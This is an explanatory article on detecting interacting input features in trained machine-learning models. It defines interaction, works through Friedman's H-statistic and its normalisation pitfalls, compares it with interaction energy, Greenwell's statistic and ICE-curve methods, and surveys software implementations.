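# Detecting Which Input Features Interact in Trained Models

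## What it means for a model's input features to interact

Two input features of a predictive model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Suppose a model predicts how often a car insurance customer will claim. Vehicle age and brand interact if a new car raises the predicted claim rate steeply for one brand and barely for the rest, but not if it raises the rate by the same amount for every brand. Words can interact too. In a film review, "not" lowers the predicted sentiment before "good" and raises it before "bad", so a fixed score for "not" cannot describe its effect.

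The idea of interaction is much older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the factorial experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at the Rothamsted agricultural station in 1843, and to the two-way analysis of variance that Ronald Fisher published in 1925. Most later methods looked for interactions in data. Since about 2000, researchers have also looked for them inside accurate predictive models, which learn interactions that nobody specified. A detector is a procedure that scores or lists the interacting feature sets of a trained model. Detectors are useful for auditing bail or credit models because a penalty that falls on one group only under certain circumstances may barely change the average effect of any single feature.

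### A table with one cell changed

Gao and Sun (2026) give a small example in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, a preprint that also presents and tests their own detector. The example model has two features, x₁ with three values and x₂ with two, and the table cells hold its predictions.

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | Additive: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | Changed: x₂ = 0 | Changed: x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
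| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 70 | **130** | 60 |

In the additive half, every prediction is 100 plus an amount for x₁ (0, −10 or −30) and an amount for x₂ (0 or 20). These amounts are the main effects, the parts of the prediction that depend on one feature alone. The steps for x₁ can be uneven because a main effect can have any shape. In the changed half, one cell in the last row has changed from 90 to 130. Raising x₂ now adds 60 in that row but 20 in the others, so no set of row and column amounts can produce all six predictions. This departure from additivity is called an interaction.

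The general definition covers any number of features. Let I be a set of two or more of them. The model f has an interaction among the features in I if nobody can write it as a sum with one term for each member of I, where each term leaves that member out:

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(x₋ᵢ), summed over every i in I,

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except xᵢ. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, illustrate it with the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄). Try the pair x₁ and x₃ first. The product x₁x₂ can go into the term that leaves out x₃, and the sine can go into the term that leaves out x₁, so the sum works and the pair does not interact. Now try x₁ and x₂. The product needs both of them, it fits into neither term, and so there is a pairwise interaction. The three features inside the sine form a higher-order interaction, meaning one among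 three or more.

When three or more features interact, every smaller set of two or more of them interacts too. For example, if x₂, x₃ and x₄ have a three-way interaction, then x₂ interacts with x₃, x₂ with x₄, and x₃ with x₄. But all the pairs can interact without a three-way interaction. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, all three pairs interact, but there is no three-way interaction because each product leaves out one feature.

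*Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses derivatives to define interaction between numeric features. Two features interact if the mixed second derivative of f, squared and averaged over the data, is above zero. This definition is convenient for smooth functions but fails for some of the most common models. According to the survey by Tsang and colleagues, it does not apply to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, however strongly the features interact. Differences over finite steps avoid this problem because they don't require derivatives. In the changed table, the effect of x₂ is 60 in the last row and 20 in the row above, a difference of 40.

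### Separating the interaction from the main effects

The definition determines whether an interaction exists, but not how much of a prediction to attribute to it. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan et al., 2019) shows that the same model can have several descriptions that seem to contradict one another. For example, logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR, which is 1 when at least one is, contain the same interaction with opposite signs, although they look like two different kinds. When all four input combinations are equally common, the interaction left after removing the main effects is a quarter of XOR, the function that is 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree, with a minus sign for AND and a plus sign for OR.

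Lengerich and colleagues therefore count as interaction only the variance that no smaller set of features can explain, a rule they take from the functional ANOVA decomposition. In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until they moved the main effects out of the interaction term.

The size of an interaction also depends on the distribution of the inputs, so a claim that an interaction is large has to specify that distribution. For example, suppose a model computes x₁x₂ from two independent features. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, neither has a main effect and all of the variance comes from the interaction. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, the interaction accounts for one seventh of the variance and the main effects account for the rest. When Lengerich and colleagues trained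 models to mimic COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that guides bail decisions, the strength of the main effects varied significantly with the data distribution they assumed.

### Partial dependence and the joint-effect surface

A model with thirty features has no table like the one above. The usual way to get one is partial dependence: the mean prediction when chosen features take given values and all the others keep the values found in the data. For a pair, the computation goes as follows. Pick a value a for the first feature and b for the second. Write those two values into every row of the data set, leave the rest of each row alone, ask the model for a prediction on each altered row, and average. Repeat for every combination of a and b on a grid. The result is the joint-effect surface of the pair, a table of the same kind as Gao and Sun's example. (Where inputs are correlated,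 some of the altered rows will be combinations that never occur in practice.)

Friedman and Popescu show that if two features do not interact, their joint-effect surface is additive. However, an additive surface does not guarantee that the features do not interact. Suppose the model is x₁x₂x₃, and x₃ is −1 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The surface for x₁ and x₂ is x₁x₂ when x₃ is 1 and −x₁x₂ when x₃ is −1. Neither surface is additive, but their average is flat, and therefore additive. Gao and Sun define the interaction of a pair on the averaged surface, so x₁ and x₂ do not interact by their definition, although they do by the general one. Both definitions are usable, but someone comparing two detectors needs to know which one each detector follows.

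### Questions to settle before running a detector

Some apparent disagreements about interactions arise because people are asking different questions. A global question is about the model's behaviour over a whole population, and a local one is about its behaviour at a single input. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the hour of the day and other features. The partial dependence curve for the hour is the average of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which shows how the prediction for one data row changes as the hour varies and the row's other features stay fixed. The ICE curves for working days have a different shape from those for days off, so the average represents many of them badly. This averaging can also conceal a bias that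 a model has learned, as Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate on the COMPAS data. An auditor asking why one person got a high score needs a local answer, while an auditor asking whether the model treats a group differently under some condition needs a global answer that doesn't average over that condition.

We can test whether a particular pair of features interacts, or whether a single feature interacts with any other. Fifty features require 1,225 tests of the first kind but only fifty of the second. If a feature interacts with nothing, f is the sum of a function of that feature alone and a function of the rest. Friedman and Popescu suggest testing single features first, then looking for the partners of those that interact, then checking whether the partners act in pairs or jointly. Their H-statistic, a measure of interaction strength, has a version for each step. Because the single-feature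 test compares whole predictions rather than averages over the third feature, it also detects the interaction in the product x₁x₂x₃, which averages out to a flat surface for every pair, though it does not identify the partners.

The most consequential choice is whether "interaction" refers to the fitted model or to the process that produced the data. The two can differ even when the model predicts well. Friedman and Popescu warn that a highly accurate model may contain substantial interactions that the true relationship lacks, particularly where inputs are correlated and the model can use one feature to capture part of another's effect. This may not matter to an auditor, because a deployed model that raises the risk score of young renters in particular does so whether or not they are in fact riskier. But a biologist looking for genes that act together wants to learn about the underlying process,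 so she would count an interaction that exists only in the model as an error.

Papers on detection define their target at different points between these two. Tsang and colleagues, in their work on network weights, define an interaction through the expected outcome given the inputs, which is a property of the data, and use the network to find it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, also look for interactions on which the outcome truly depends, and try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported interactions that are false. Gao and Sun take a middle position, counting an interaction as real if the same learning algorithm, trained on fresh rows, learns it again at a strength that matters. They openly accept that, under this definition, a proxy pair, which appears to interact only because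 one of its features is correlated with a member of the true pair, can count as real if the algorithm makes the same substitution every time. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but a reader who takes "real" to mean "true of the world" will misread their results.

### Why almost every pair interacts a little

A fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features, even if the data contain none. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a function of x₁, a function of x₂, and noise. A decision tree splits the rows on x₁ and then, within one branch, on x₂. The best split point for x₂ depends partly on the noise in that branch's rows, and the other branch has different rows with different noise. The estimated effect of x₂ therefore differs slightly between the branches, which is an interaction by definition. An ensemble adds up hundreds of such trees, and the total is exactly additive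 only if their errors cancel in every region created by the splits. Friedman and Popescu call the cause "sampling fluctuations".

In a neural network, features combine non-additively at a shared hidden unit, which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights in a trained network are generally nonzero, so every feature feeds into every unit in the first layer. Tsang and colleagues observe that the connections alone would therefore imply that all features interact.

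Most of these interactions are tiny. Gao and Sun trained pairs of models on separate samples of artificial data that contained only main effects, then looked at the false pairs that still passed their test after they removed its minimum size. The median strength that the second model reproduced was 0.08% of the spread of the predictions for boosted trees and 0.16% for a neural network. On other artificial data that did contain interactions, the corresponding figure for the true pairs was 24%. Real data will rarely have a gap that wide. Even some textbook interactions are faint. A standard set of ten test functions labels a pair as interacting if its features share a term of the formula. Gao and Sun calculated that 40 of the 104 labelled pairs had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and two of the 40 had no interaction at all over the range of inputs in use. Since nearly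 every pair in a trained model interacts at least slightly, it is more useful to ask how strongly a pair interacts, and how strongly it would appear to interact if there were no real interaction to find.

### Dependence on the output scale

The product x₁x₂ is a standard example of an interaction. For positive inputs, its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues tested this with a family of functions that changes gradually from log(x₁x₂) to x₁x₂. Their procedure found no interaction in log(x₁x₂), but an XOR-like pattern appeared as soon as the function included any of the product, and it grew as the product's share increased.

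Whether two features interact can depend on the units in which the model's output is read. In practice, this matters most for classification. A logistic model adds up contributions in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and then converts the total into a probability p. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2. The features don't interact in log-odds, but they do in probability. Switching on the second feature raises the probability by 10 points, from 1.8% to 11.9%, if the first is off, and by 38 points, from 11.9% to 50%, if the first is on. If the log-odds start at −2 instead, both rises are 38 points, because the curve is symmetric about 50%. A test that compared only those four predictions would therefore miss the interaction in probability.

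Medical statisticians have long dealt with interactions that depend on the scale used to measure an effect. If a treatment changes the log-odds by the same amount for every patient, its effect on absolute risk must vary with the patient's starting risk, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains. In *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023), one data set shows an interaction in a model of the probabilities but none in models of their logarithm or of the log-odds. The paper interprets this to mean that the effects multiply, and that the two null results are not evidence against a biological interaction. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately on each of these three scales.

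Some interactions remain under any change of scale, though. In the changed table, x₂ takes the prediction from 90 to 110 in the middle row and from 70 to 130 in the last. The second range extends past the first at both ends, so the last row has the larger effect under any increasing transformation. The interaction in XOR also remains, because the effect of one input changes sign with the other. Such findings are more robust than those in which an effect merely grows or shrinks, and checking which kind one has takes almost no effort.

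In the remaining cases, the choice of scale has to depend on how the results will be used. Gao and Sun test a motor insurance model on the logarithm of the claim rate because the insurer's tariff adds its factors on that scale. Someone asking whether applicants from one group face a higher chance of refusal has a good reason to stay with probabilities. Probabilities near 0 or 1 need care because large differences in log-odds become very small differences in probability there. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which deals with decision models that often return probabilities above 0.95, recommends converting back to log-odds and notes that this requires only the returned probabilities. Those probabilities need enough decimal places, because a probability rounded to 1.00 has no finite log-odds.

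### What access a detector needs

Methods based on partial dependence or on altering a single input need only the model's predictions and some realistic rows to alter. Other methods use a network's weights or the structure of a tree ensemble, and tests that retrain the model also need the training data and the learning algorithm. An outside auditor who can only query the model is limited to methods that use predictions alone, of which the H-statistic is the oldest in wide use.

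## Measuring interaction strength with Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic is the share of the variation in a pair's joint-effect surface that two separate curves, one for each feature, fail to reproduce. Friedman and Popescu define it on centred functions: they shift the model f and every partial dependence function so that each has a mean of zero over the data. Without this step, the mean prediction would be in the surface once and in the two curves twice, and even an additive model would leave a remainder. Let F₁ and F₂ be the centred partial dependence of two single features, and F₁₂ their centred joint-effect surface. If the features don't interact, F₁₂ = F₁ + F₂. The pairwise statistic measures how far this equation fails:

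H²₁₂ = Σ (F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / Σ F₁₂²

Both sums run over the rows of the data, and each function takes the row's own feature values.

The earlier small table, in which one prediction changed from 90 to 130, has six cells. If they are equally common, removing both main effects leaves 6.7 and −6.7 in each of the first two rows, and −13.3 and 13.3 in the last. The mean square of these six numbers, 89, is the interaction energy of the pair. The variance of the six predictions is 389, so H² is 89/389, or 0.23. The square root of the energy, 9.4, gives the strength of the interaction in the units of the prediction. Friedman and Popescu plot H, which would be 0.48 here, so anyone comparing published values has to check whether they are H or H².

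The total statistic shows whether a feature interacts with anything at all. It compares the whole prediction with the sum of F₁ and F₋₁, the partial dependence on every feature except x₁:

H²₁ = Σ (f − F₁ − F₋₁)² / Σ f²

The three-way statistic isolates the part of a joint effect that no pair explains:

H²₁₂₃ = Σ (F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃)² / Σ F₁₂₃²

Each main effect appears in two of the three pair surfaces, so subtracting all three surfaces removes it twice instead of once. The last three terms add each main effect back once.

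Friedman and Popescu tested the statistics on 5,000 artificial rows with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect on the outcome. The formula contained a three-way interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and a pairwise one between x₄ and x₅. They subtracted from each statistic its average over ten simulated data sets without interactions. The total statistic was high for x₁, x₂ and x₃, lower for x₄ and x₅, and negligible for the other five features they plotted. The pairwise values for x₁ showed that it interacts only with x₂ and x₃, and the three-way value showed that the three act jointly. On house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the same steps indicated that the number of rooms interacts with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, with no sign of a three-way interaction involving rooms. They warn that results on real data are seldom as clear-cut as in their artificial example.

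### Estimating H from predictions

The pairwise statistic takes four steps:

1. Draw n rows from the data.
2. Compute F₁₂ at the values of x₁ and x₂ found in each of the n rows. Each result is a mean of n predictions, so this step costs n² predictions.
3. Repeat step 2 for x₁ alone and for x₂ alone, at n² predictions each.
4. Subtract from each of the three sets of averages its own mean, then compute the two sums.

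The first pair costs 3n² predictions. Later pairs cost less because they reuse the curves for single features. The total statistic needs F₁ and F₋₁, and both are averages over the same n² altered rows: F₁ holds x₁ fixed and averages over the other features, while F₋₁ does the reverse. A program that stores its predictions therefore needs only one set. (*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives 2n² predictions for a pair and 3n² for the total statistic, apparently with the two figures swapped.)

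With 500 rows, each function takes 250,000 predictions. A model with 30 features needs 7.5 million predictions for all its single curves and total statistics, and another 109 million for its 435 pairs. Gao and Sun reduce the number of predictions by evaluating each surface on a grid of 12 values per feature instead of at the data rows. A pair then takes 144 predictions for every row that supplies values for the other features, so the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of rows rather than to its square. With their 3,000 rows, each pair takes 432,000 predictions, while the method above takes 9 million for F₁₂ alone. The single curves need no extra predictions because they are the row and column means of the same table.

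Screening also reduces the number of pairs to test. The documentation of the R package *hstats* suggests computing the total statistic for all p features, then testing pairs only among the roughly √p features that score highest. For 50 features, that means about 21 pairs instead of 1,225. If the features are independent, the energy of a pair can't exceed the numerator of the total statistic for either feature, so a feature with a low total can't have a strong pairwise interaction. Screening can still miss pairs if many more than √p features interact.

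Most users also work with a sample of the rows, sometimes a very small one. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, used 20 rows for a random forest with 17 features, and the calculation still took 79 seconds on a laptop. They note that sampling increases the variance of both the partial dependence estimates and H. By default, *hstats* draws 500 rows, and its documentation describes the estimates as "typically not very robust". The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, n, while the number of predictions grows with n², so halving the error takes sixteen times as many predictions. Molnar recommends repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the values settle, which is worth doing before interpreting the order of two similar scores.

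Sampling can change the estimated size of an interaction that the model contains, but it can't create one that the model lacks. If x₁ and x₂ don't interact in f, the numerator is exactly zero for any sample of rows, provided that all three functions use the same rows. In the *hstats* documentation, for example, a linear model of iris measurements scores 0.

### Why H can exceed 1

A share should lie between 0 and 1, and it does on Gao and Sun's grid, where each cell's weight is the product of its row weight and column weight. These weights make the main effects and the interaction uncorrelated over the grid, so the variation of the surface equals the main-effect energy plus the interaction energy. Friedman and Popescu instead sum over the observed data rows. If the two features are correlated in those rows, the main effects and the interaction can partly cancel, and the surface may vary less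 than the interaction does, which would put the share above 1.

Consider a model that predicts (x₁ − x₂)², where each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. If the features are independent, H² is 0.8. Suppose instead that x₂ copies x₁ in 90% of the rows and is an independent draw in the rest. Most observed predictions are then zero, and the surface hardly varies over the observed rows. But F₁ and F₂ still average over now-rare combinations such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, so they keep their shape. Subtracting them leaves a remainder with about three times the mean square of the surface itself, and H² rises to 3.0 even though the model is the same. A value above 1 is a sign that the calculation relied on unrealistic inputs, and the *hstats* documentation explains it the same way.

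### Why there is no agreed cutoff

Nobody has proposed a general cutoff for H that separates real interactions from noise. One seems unlikely to work, because the size of the small interactions that a model learns from noise depends on the number of rows, how noisy the outcome is and the learning algorithm. Friedman and Popescu therefore refit the model to simulated additive data to see what values H takes when there are no interactions. Without this comparison, people choose a cutoff by eye.

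Inglis and colleagues chose a cutoff for a boosted-tree model of cervical cancer risk, trained on part of a data set of 858 patients. After looking at a histogram of the scores, they kept the eight pairs above 0.08. They had computed the scores in log-odds and without the denominator, so 0.08 corresponds to a typical departure from additivity of about 8% in the odds of cancer. A doctor could form an opinion on whether a departure of that size matters. However, when Inglis and colleagues plotted the surface for one of the eight pairs, a patient's number of past sexually transmitted diseases and her number of sexual partners, it was flat, so the cutoff had admitted a pair with no visible interaction.

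### A negligible pair with a perfect score

The denominator of the pairwise statistic causes a more serious problem. Gao and Sun demonstrate it with a model of four independent features, each equal to −1 or 1 with the same probability:

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + e·x₃x₄

Here e is a small number, so the interaction between x₁ and x₂ matters far more than the one between x₃ and x₄.

For x₁ and x₂, the term in e averages to zero and the surface is 10x₁ + x₁x₂. The single curves are F₁ = 10x₁ and F₂ = 0. Subtracting both from the surface leaves x₁x₂, whose square is always 1. The square of the surface is 101 + 20x₂, which averages 101, so H² is 1/101, or about 0.01.

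For x₃ and x₄, the first two terms of f average to zero, so the surface is e·x₃x₄. Both single curves are zero, so the remainder is the whole surface. The numerator and denominator are both e², which makes H² equal to 1 for any nonzero e, whether 0.1 or 0.000001. As e shrinks towards zero, the model gets arbitrarily close to the truth, but H² still ranks the negligible pair first.

For x₂ and x₃ the surface is flat, so H² is 0/0. Gao and Sun point out that assigning a value to this case would not fix the statistic, because surfaces arbitrarily close to flat can have any H² between 0 and 1. In a trained model, two irrelevant features nearly always have a close-to-flat surface whose small variations come from fitting noise. H² depends on the shape of those variations but not on their size.

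Gao and Sun also give the exact condition for a reversal. Let Δ be the interaction energy of a pair and M the energy of its two main effects together. On their grid, H² = Δ/(M + Δ). Suppose pair u has the stronger interaction, so that Δᵤ > Δᵥ > 0. Then H² ranks v above u if and only if

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ

In the example, this ratio is 100 for the real pair and 0 for the negligible one. H² and the energy would rank pairs in the same order if all pairs had equally strong main effects, so every reversal comes from differences in M. Adding a main effect to a model doesn't change the energy of any pair, but it can bring H² arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing 10x₁ with 100x₁, for instance, would lower the real pair's H² to 1/10,001.

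The energy has a guarantee that H² lacks. Let d be the strength of the weakest true interaction, meaning the square root of its energy, and suppose that every estimated surface is less than d/2 away from the true one in root-mean-square terms. Removing the main effects can't increase this error. Every pair without an interaction then has an estimated strength below d/2, every interacting pair has one above d/2, and ranking by energy puts all the interacting pairs first. (The guarantee doesn't cover interactions that cancel on average.)

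The total statistic does not have this problem, because all features share the denominator Σ f². In the example, it is 1/(101 + e²) for x₁ and e²/(101 + e²) for x₃, which correctly ranks x₁ above x₃. Screening features by their totals first, as Friedman and Popescu propose, would remove x₃ and x₄ before anyone computed a misleading pairwise score. The risk is greatest when someone computes the pairwise statistic for every pair and sorts the results.

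### Tests on data with known interactions

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, ran into the problem apparently without looking for it. They simulated 500 rows from a standard benchmark that Friedman had published in 1991:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The simulated data have ten independent features, uniform between 0 and 1. Only x₁ and x₂ interact, and x₆ to x₁₀ have no effect on the response. Greenwell and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model and computed H with the function built into the *gbm* package. To their surprise, the two highest scores went to x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀, and H did not seem to detect the real pair. They offered no explanation. They were also promoting their own statistic, which ranked the real pair first, and they report only one data set, so the result shows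 that H can fail this way but not how often.

The failure is unsurprising given the formula. Integrating it over the range of the inputs gives an H² of about 0.16 for x₁ and x₂, because most of their joint effect consists of main effects. A pair of irrelevant features ranks higher if interaction accounts for more than about 16% of the variance in its joint effect, even if that variance is tiny.

Inglis and colleagues identified the denominator as the cause. They simulated 1,000 rows from the same benchmark, trained a random forest, and drew heatmaps of H with and without the denominator. Both showed the interaction between x₁ and x₂. The heatmap with the denominator also showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant features, and these mostly disappeared without it. Faint false interactions remained between features that do affect the outcome, which Inglis and colleagues attribute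 to random forests pulling predictions towards the mean. When they made x₄ and x₅ strongly correlated, a moderate false interaction appeared between those two even without the denominator. The comparison is visual and gives no counts, but it keeps the model fixed and changes only the denominator, which Greenwell and colleagues had not done.

Gao and Sun compared H² with the energy on twelve functions with known interactions, using 10,000 rows and 32 repetitions per function. They trained the models with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. On their main measure, Recall@15, the share of the true pairs that rank among the top 15, H² scored 0.48 and the energy scored 0.88 on the same fitted models and grids. Average precision, which scores the whole ranking, was 0.38 for H² and 0.90 for the energy. Gao and Sun's own method ranks pairs by energy, so they had an interest in this outcome,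 but the comparison is hard to fault because the two measures differ only in the division. The *hstats* package, which they ran separately, scored 0.46, so the low figure for H² is unlikely to be an error in their code.

They also traced the cause in 96 of the runs. Of the false pairs that H² placed in its top 15, 88% joined two irrelevant features. When they compared each true pair with each false pair, the energy put 99.4% of the comparisons in the right order, and H² reversed 7.5% of those. In a model with 425 false pairs, that reversal rate puts about 32 of them ahead of a typical true pair, enough to fill the top 15 twice. In the reversed comparisons, the median ratio M/Δ was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, as the condition requires.

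One run with 435 pairs illustrates the mechanism. The ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H². The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features, with energies four to five orders of magnitude smaller than the weakest true pair's.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.88 depends on having many irrelevant features, whose pairs multiply quickly, and on true interactions between features with large main effects, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of all models. An insurer's model with nine carefully chosen rating factors has only 36 pairs, and few, if any, join two irrelevant features. H² would probably distort the ranking less there, though it could still reverse the order of two real interactions.

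### Which version to use

The normalised statistic has the advantage of being a unitless number that is easy to interpret, as the share of a pair's joint variation that comes from interaction. Molnar counts this among its strengths and adds that the statistic is therefore comparable across features and even across models, but this is true only of the units. A value of 0.3 always means 30% of the pair's joint variation, which may be very large for one pair and trivial for another. The *hstats* documentation warns against comparing pairs for this reason.

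H² is the right choice for studying one pair of features whose joint effect is known to matter. Suppose an analyst wants to describe the effects of vehicle age and engine power to a regulator with two separate charts. If H² is 0.01, the charts together capture 99% of the variation in the joint effect, but if H² is 0.4, they would mislead the regulator. The analyst couldn't judge this from the energy without something to compare it with. H² is also suitable for comparing the same pair across models whose outputs have different units.

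The evidence clearly favours the energy or its square root for ranking pairs or choosing which ones to add to a simpler model. The square root is in the units of the prediction, so people who know the application can judge its size. Its drawback is that a value means little without those units. For example, a strength of 0.15 is a large effect on the logarithm of a claim rate but a negligible one on a house price in dollars.

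Friedman and Popescu had already described a version that avoids both difficulties. They observed that an interaction could be highly significant yet have little influence on the predictions, and suggested that anyone interested only in influential interactions should replace the denominator of the pairwise statistic with Σ f², the denominator of the total statistic. Every pair then has the same denominator, so the pairs rank in the same order as they do by energy. The result is still a unit-free share, but of the variation in the whole model. With e = 0.01 in the four-feature example, the versions compare as follows.

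| Version | Divides by | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise H² | Variation of the pair's surface | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Square root of the energy | Nothing | 1 | 0.01 |
| H² with the shared denominator | Variation of all predictions | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |

All three versions average over the population, so they understate interactions that affect few people. Suppose a model applies a 20-point penalty to applicants who have both of two independent traits, each found in 5% of applicants. The square root of the energy is only about 1 point, because only one applicant in 400 has both traits. An auditor looking for harm to a small group would have to examine the surface itself or restrict the data to that group.

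### What current software computes

Several programs report a statistic called H, but they don't all compute the same quantity. The *hstats* package offers the total, pairwise and three-way statistics for any model that returns predictions, including models with several outputs. By default it squares and normalises the pairwise values, though the user can switch off both settings, and it computes them only for the features with the highest totals. It also computes the share of the variation in the whole model's predictions that the main effects together leave unexplained. In the package's documentation, this share is 0.10 for a boosted-tree model of about 14,000 house sales in Miami, so the main effects explain 90% of the variation. The calculation for six features took two seconds on a laptop.

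The *vivid* package by Inglis and colleagues draws heatmaps and networks of the square root of the energy, which they also label H. Molnar gives a similar unnormalised formula, but as printed it takes the square root of the sum over rows instead of the mean. Its value therefore grows with sample size, and for 500 rows it is about 22 times the figure Inglis and colleagues would report. Molnar also lists implementations in the R packages *iml*, *gbm* and *pre* and in PiML for Python. The output scale can also differ: for classification with two classes, Inglis and colleagues use log-odds, whereas Molnar's example, a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins, uses probabilities. Comparing two published values of H therefore requires knowing whether each is squared, what it was divided by, how many rows were used and which scale the model's output was on.

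No version of H describes the form of an interaction, so the usual next step is to plot the surface of each high-scoring pair. Inglis and colleagues suggest plotting F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂, which the numerator of H squares, so the plot shows where the score comes from. For the Miami houses, *hstats* measured a strong interaction between a building's age and its distance from the ocean, and the plots showed that age affects the price less for houses closer to the ocean.

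## Measuring interaction by how much a feature's effect varies

If a feature x₁ doesn't interact with any other feature, the model is g(x₁) plus a function of the remaining features, so moving x₁ from a to b changes the prediction by g(b) − g(a) in every row of the data. If the change differs between rows, x₁ interacts with at least one other feature. Several detectors check for this by comparing a feature's effect across contexts, meaning fixed values of the other features, whereas the H-statistic compares a pair's surface with the sum of the two features' individual curves. These detectors differ mainly in how much they average before comparing, and averaging hides some interactions.

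### The spread of partial dependence curves

Greenwell and colleagues proposed a statistic for pairs that starts from a simple measure of importance: a feature matters if its partial dependence curve varies a lot, and matters little if the curve is nearly flat. They use the standard deviation of the curve as the measure. For a pair, the computation has four steps:

1. Compute the joint-effect surface on a grid.
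2. Hold x₂ at one of its values and take the standard deviation of the surface as x₁ varies.
3. Repeat step 2 for every value of x₂, then take the standard deviation of the results.
4. Swap the two features, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the two answers.

In the small table with one changed cell, the effect of x₂ has a standard deviation of 14.1 in each of the first two rows and 42.4 in the last, and these three numbers have a standard deviation of 16.3. In the other direction, the effect of x₁ has a standard deviation of 15.3 when x₂ is 0 and 10 when x₂ is 1, and these two numbers have a standard deviation of 3.7. The score is the average of 16.3 and 3.7, which is 10. In the additive table, both directions give 0.

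Greenwell and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 rows from Friedman's benchmark, and their statistic clearly ranked the only pair of features that interact first. The benchmark suits the statistic well because the size of x₁'s effect varies with x₂. In the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂), x₁ has no effect when x₂ is 0 and a large effect when x₂ is 1.

The statistic fails when an effect changes direction but keeps its size. Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and each feature is −1 or 1. When x₂ is 1, the curve for x₁ rises from −1 to 1, and when x₂ is −1, it falls from 1 to −1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the standard deviation of those two values is 0. Swapping the two features also gives 0, so the score is 0. But the model's output is entirely due to interaction, and H² is 1. This is a serious weakness in an audit, where the auditor may be looking for a feature that helps one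 group and harms another.

Main effects also change the score. If we add them to the same model, making it b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + x₁x₂ with both coefficients between 0 and 1, the score is b₁ + b₂. It is 2 when both coefficients are 1, 1.1 when one is 1 and the other is 0.1, and 0 when both are 0, although the interaction is the same each time. Weaker main effects therefore lower this score, whereas they raise H².

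### Centred and derivative ICE curves

In 2015, Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE curves, one for each row of the data. Curves that differ in shape, not just in height, are a sign of interaction, but the two kinds of difference are easy to confuse on a raw plot.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on GADGET, a method for splitting data into regions, using the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, whose features lie between −1 and 1 and average zero. For a row with x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = −0.8, the ICE curve for x₁ is 1.5x₁ − 0.3. The value of x₃ affects only the height of the curve, because x₃ does not interact with x₁. Subtracting each curve's mean removes the height and leaves x₁ + x₁x₂. Subtracting the average of all the centred curves, which is x₁, then leaves the interaction, x₁x₂. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for any model, what remains after the two subtractions depends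 only on the interactions of x₁.

The numerator of the total H-statistic also contains the square of this remainder, but the ICE version computes the remainder for every row at every grid value of x₁. With 500 rows, using a grid of 20 values reduces the number of predictions per feature from 250,000 to 10,000.

Plotting the slopes of the curves also removes their differences in height. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, describe the derivative ICE plot of Goldstein and colleagues, which draws the slope of every curve, with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature in a panel below. If the feature doesn't interact, all the curves have the same slope at each value, and the standard deviation is zero. If it does, the lower panel shows where in the feature's range its effect varies. Tree ensembles need some smoothing first because their predictions change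 in steps, which makes the slope zero almost everywhere.

ICE curves can reveal interactions that don't appear in any pairwise surface. In the model x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that are −1 or 1 equally often, averaging over the third feature makes every pair's joint-effect surface zero, so the interaction energy and Greenwell's score are 0 for all three pairs. However, each ICE curve for x₁ has slope x₂x₃, so half the curves rise and half fall. Their slopes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

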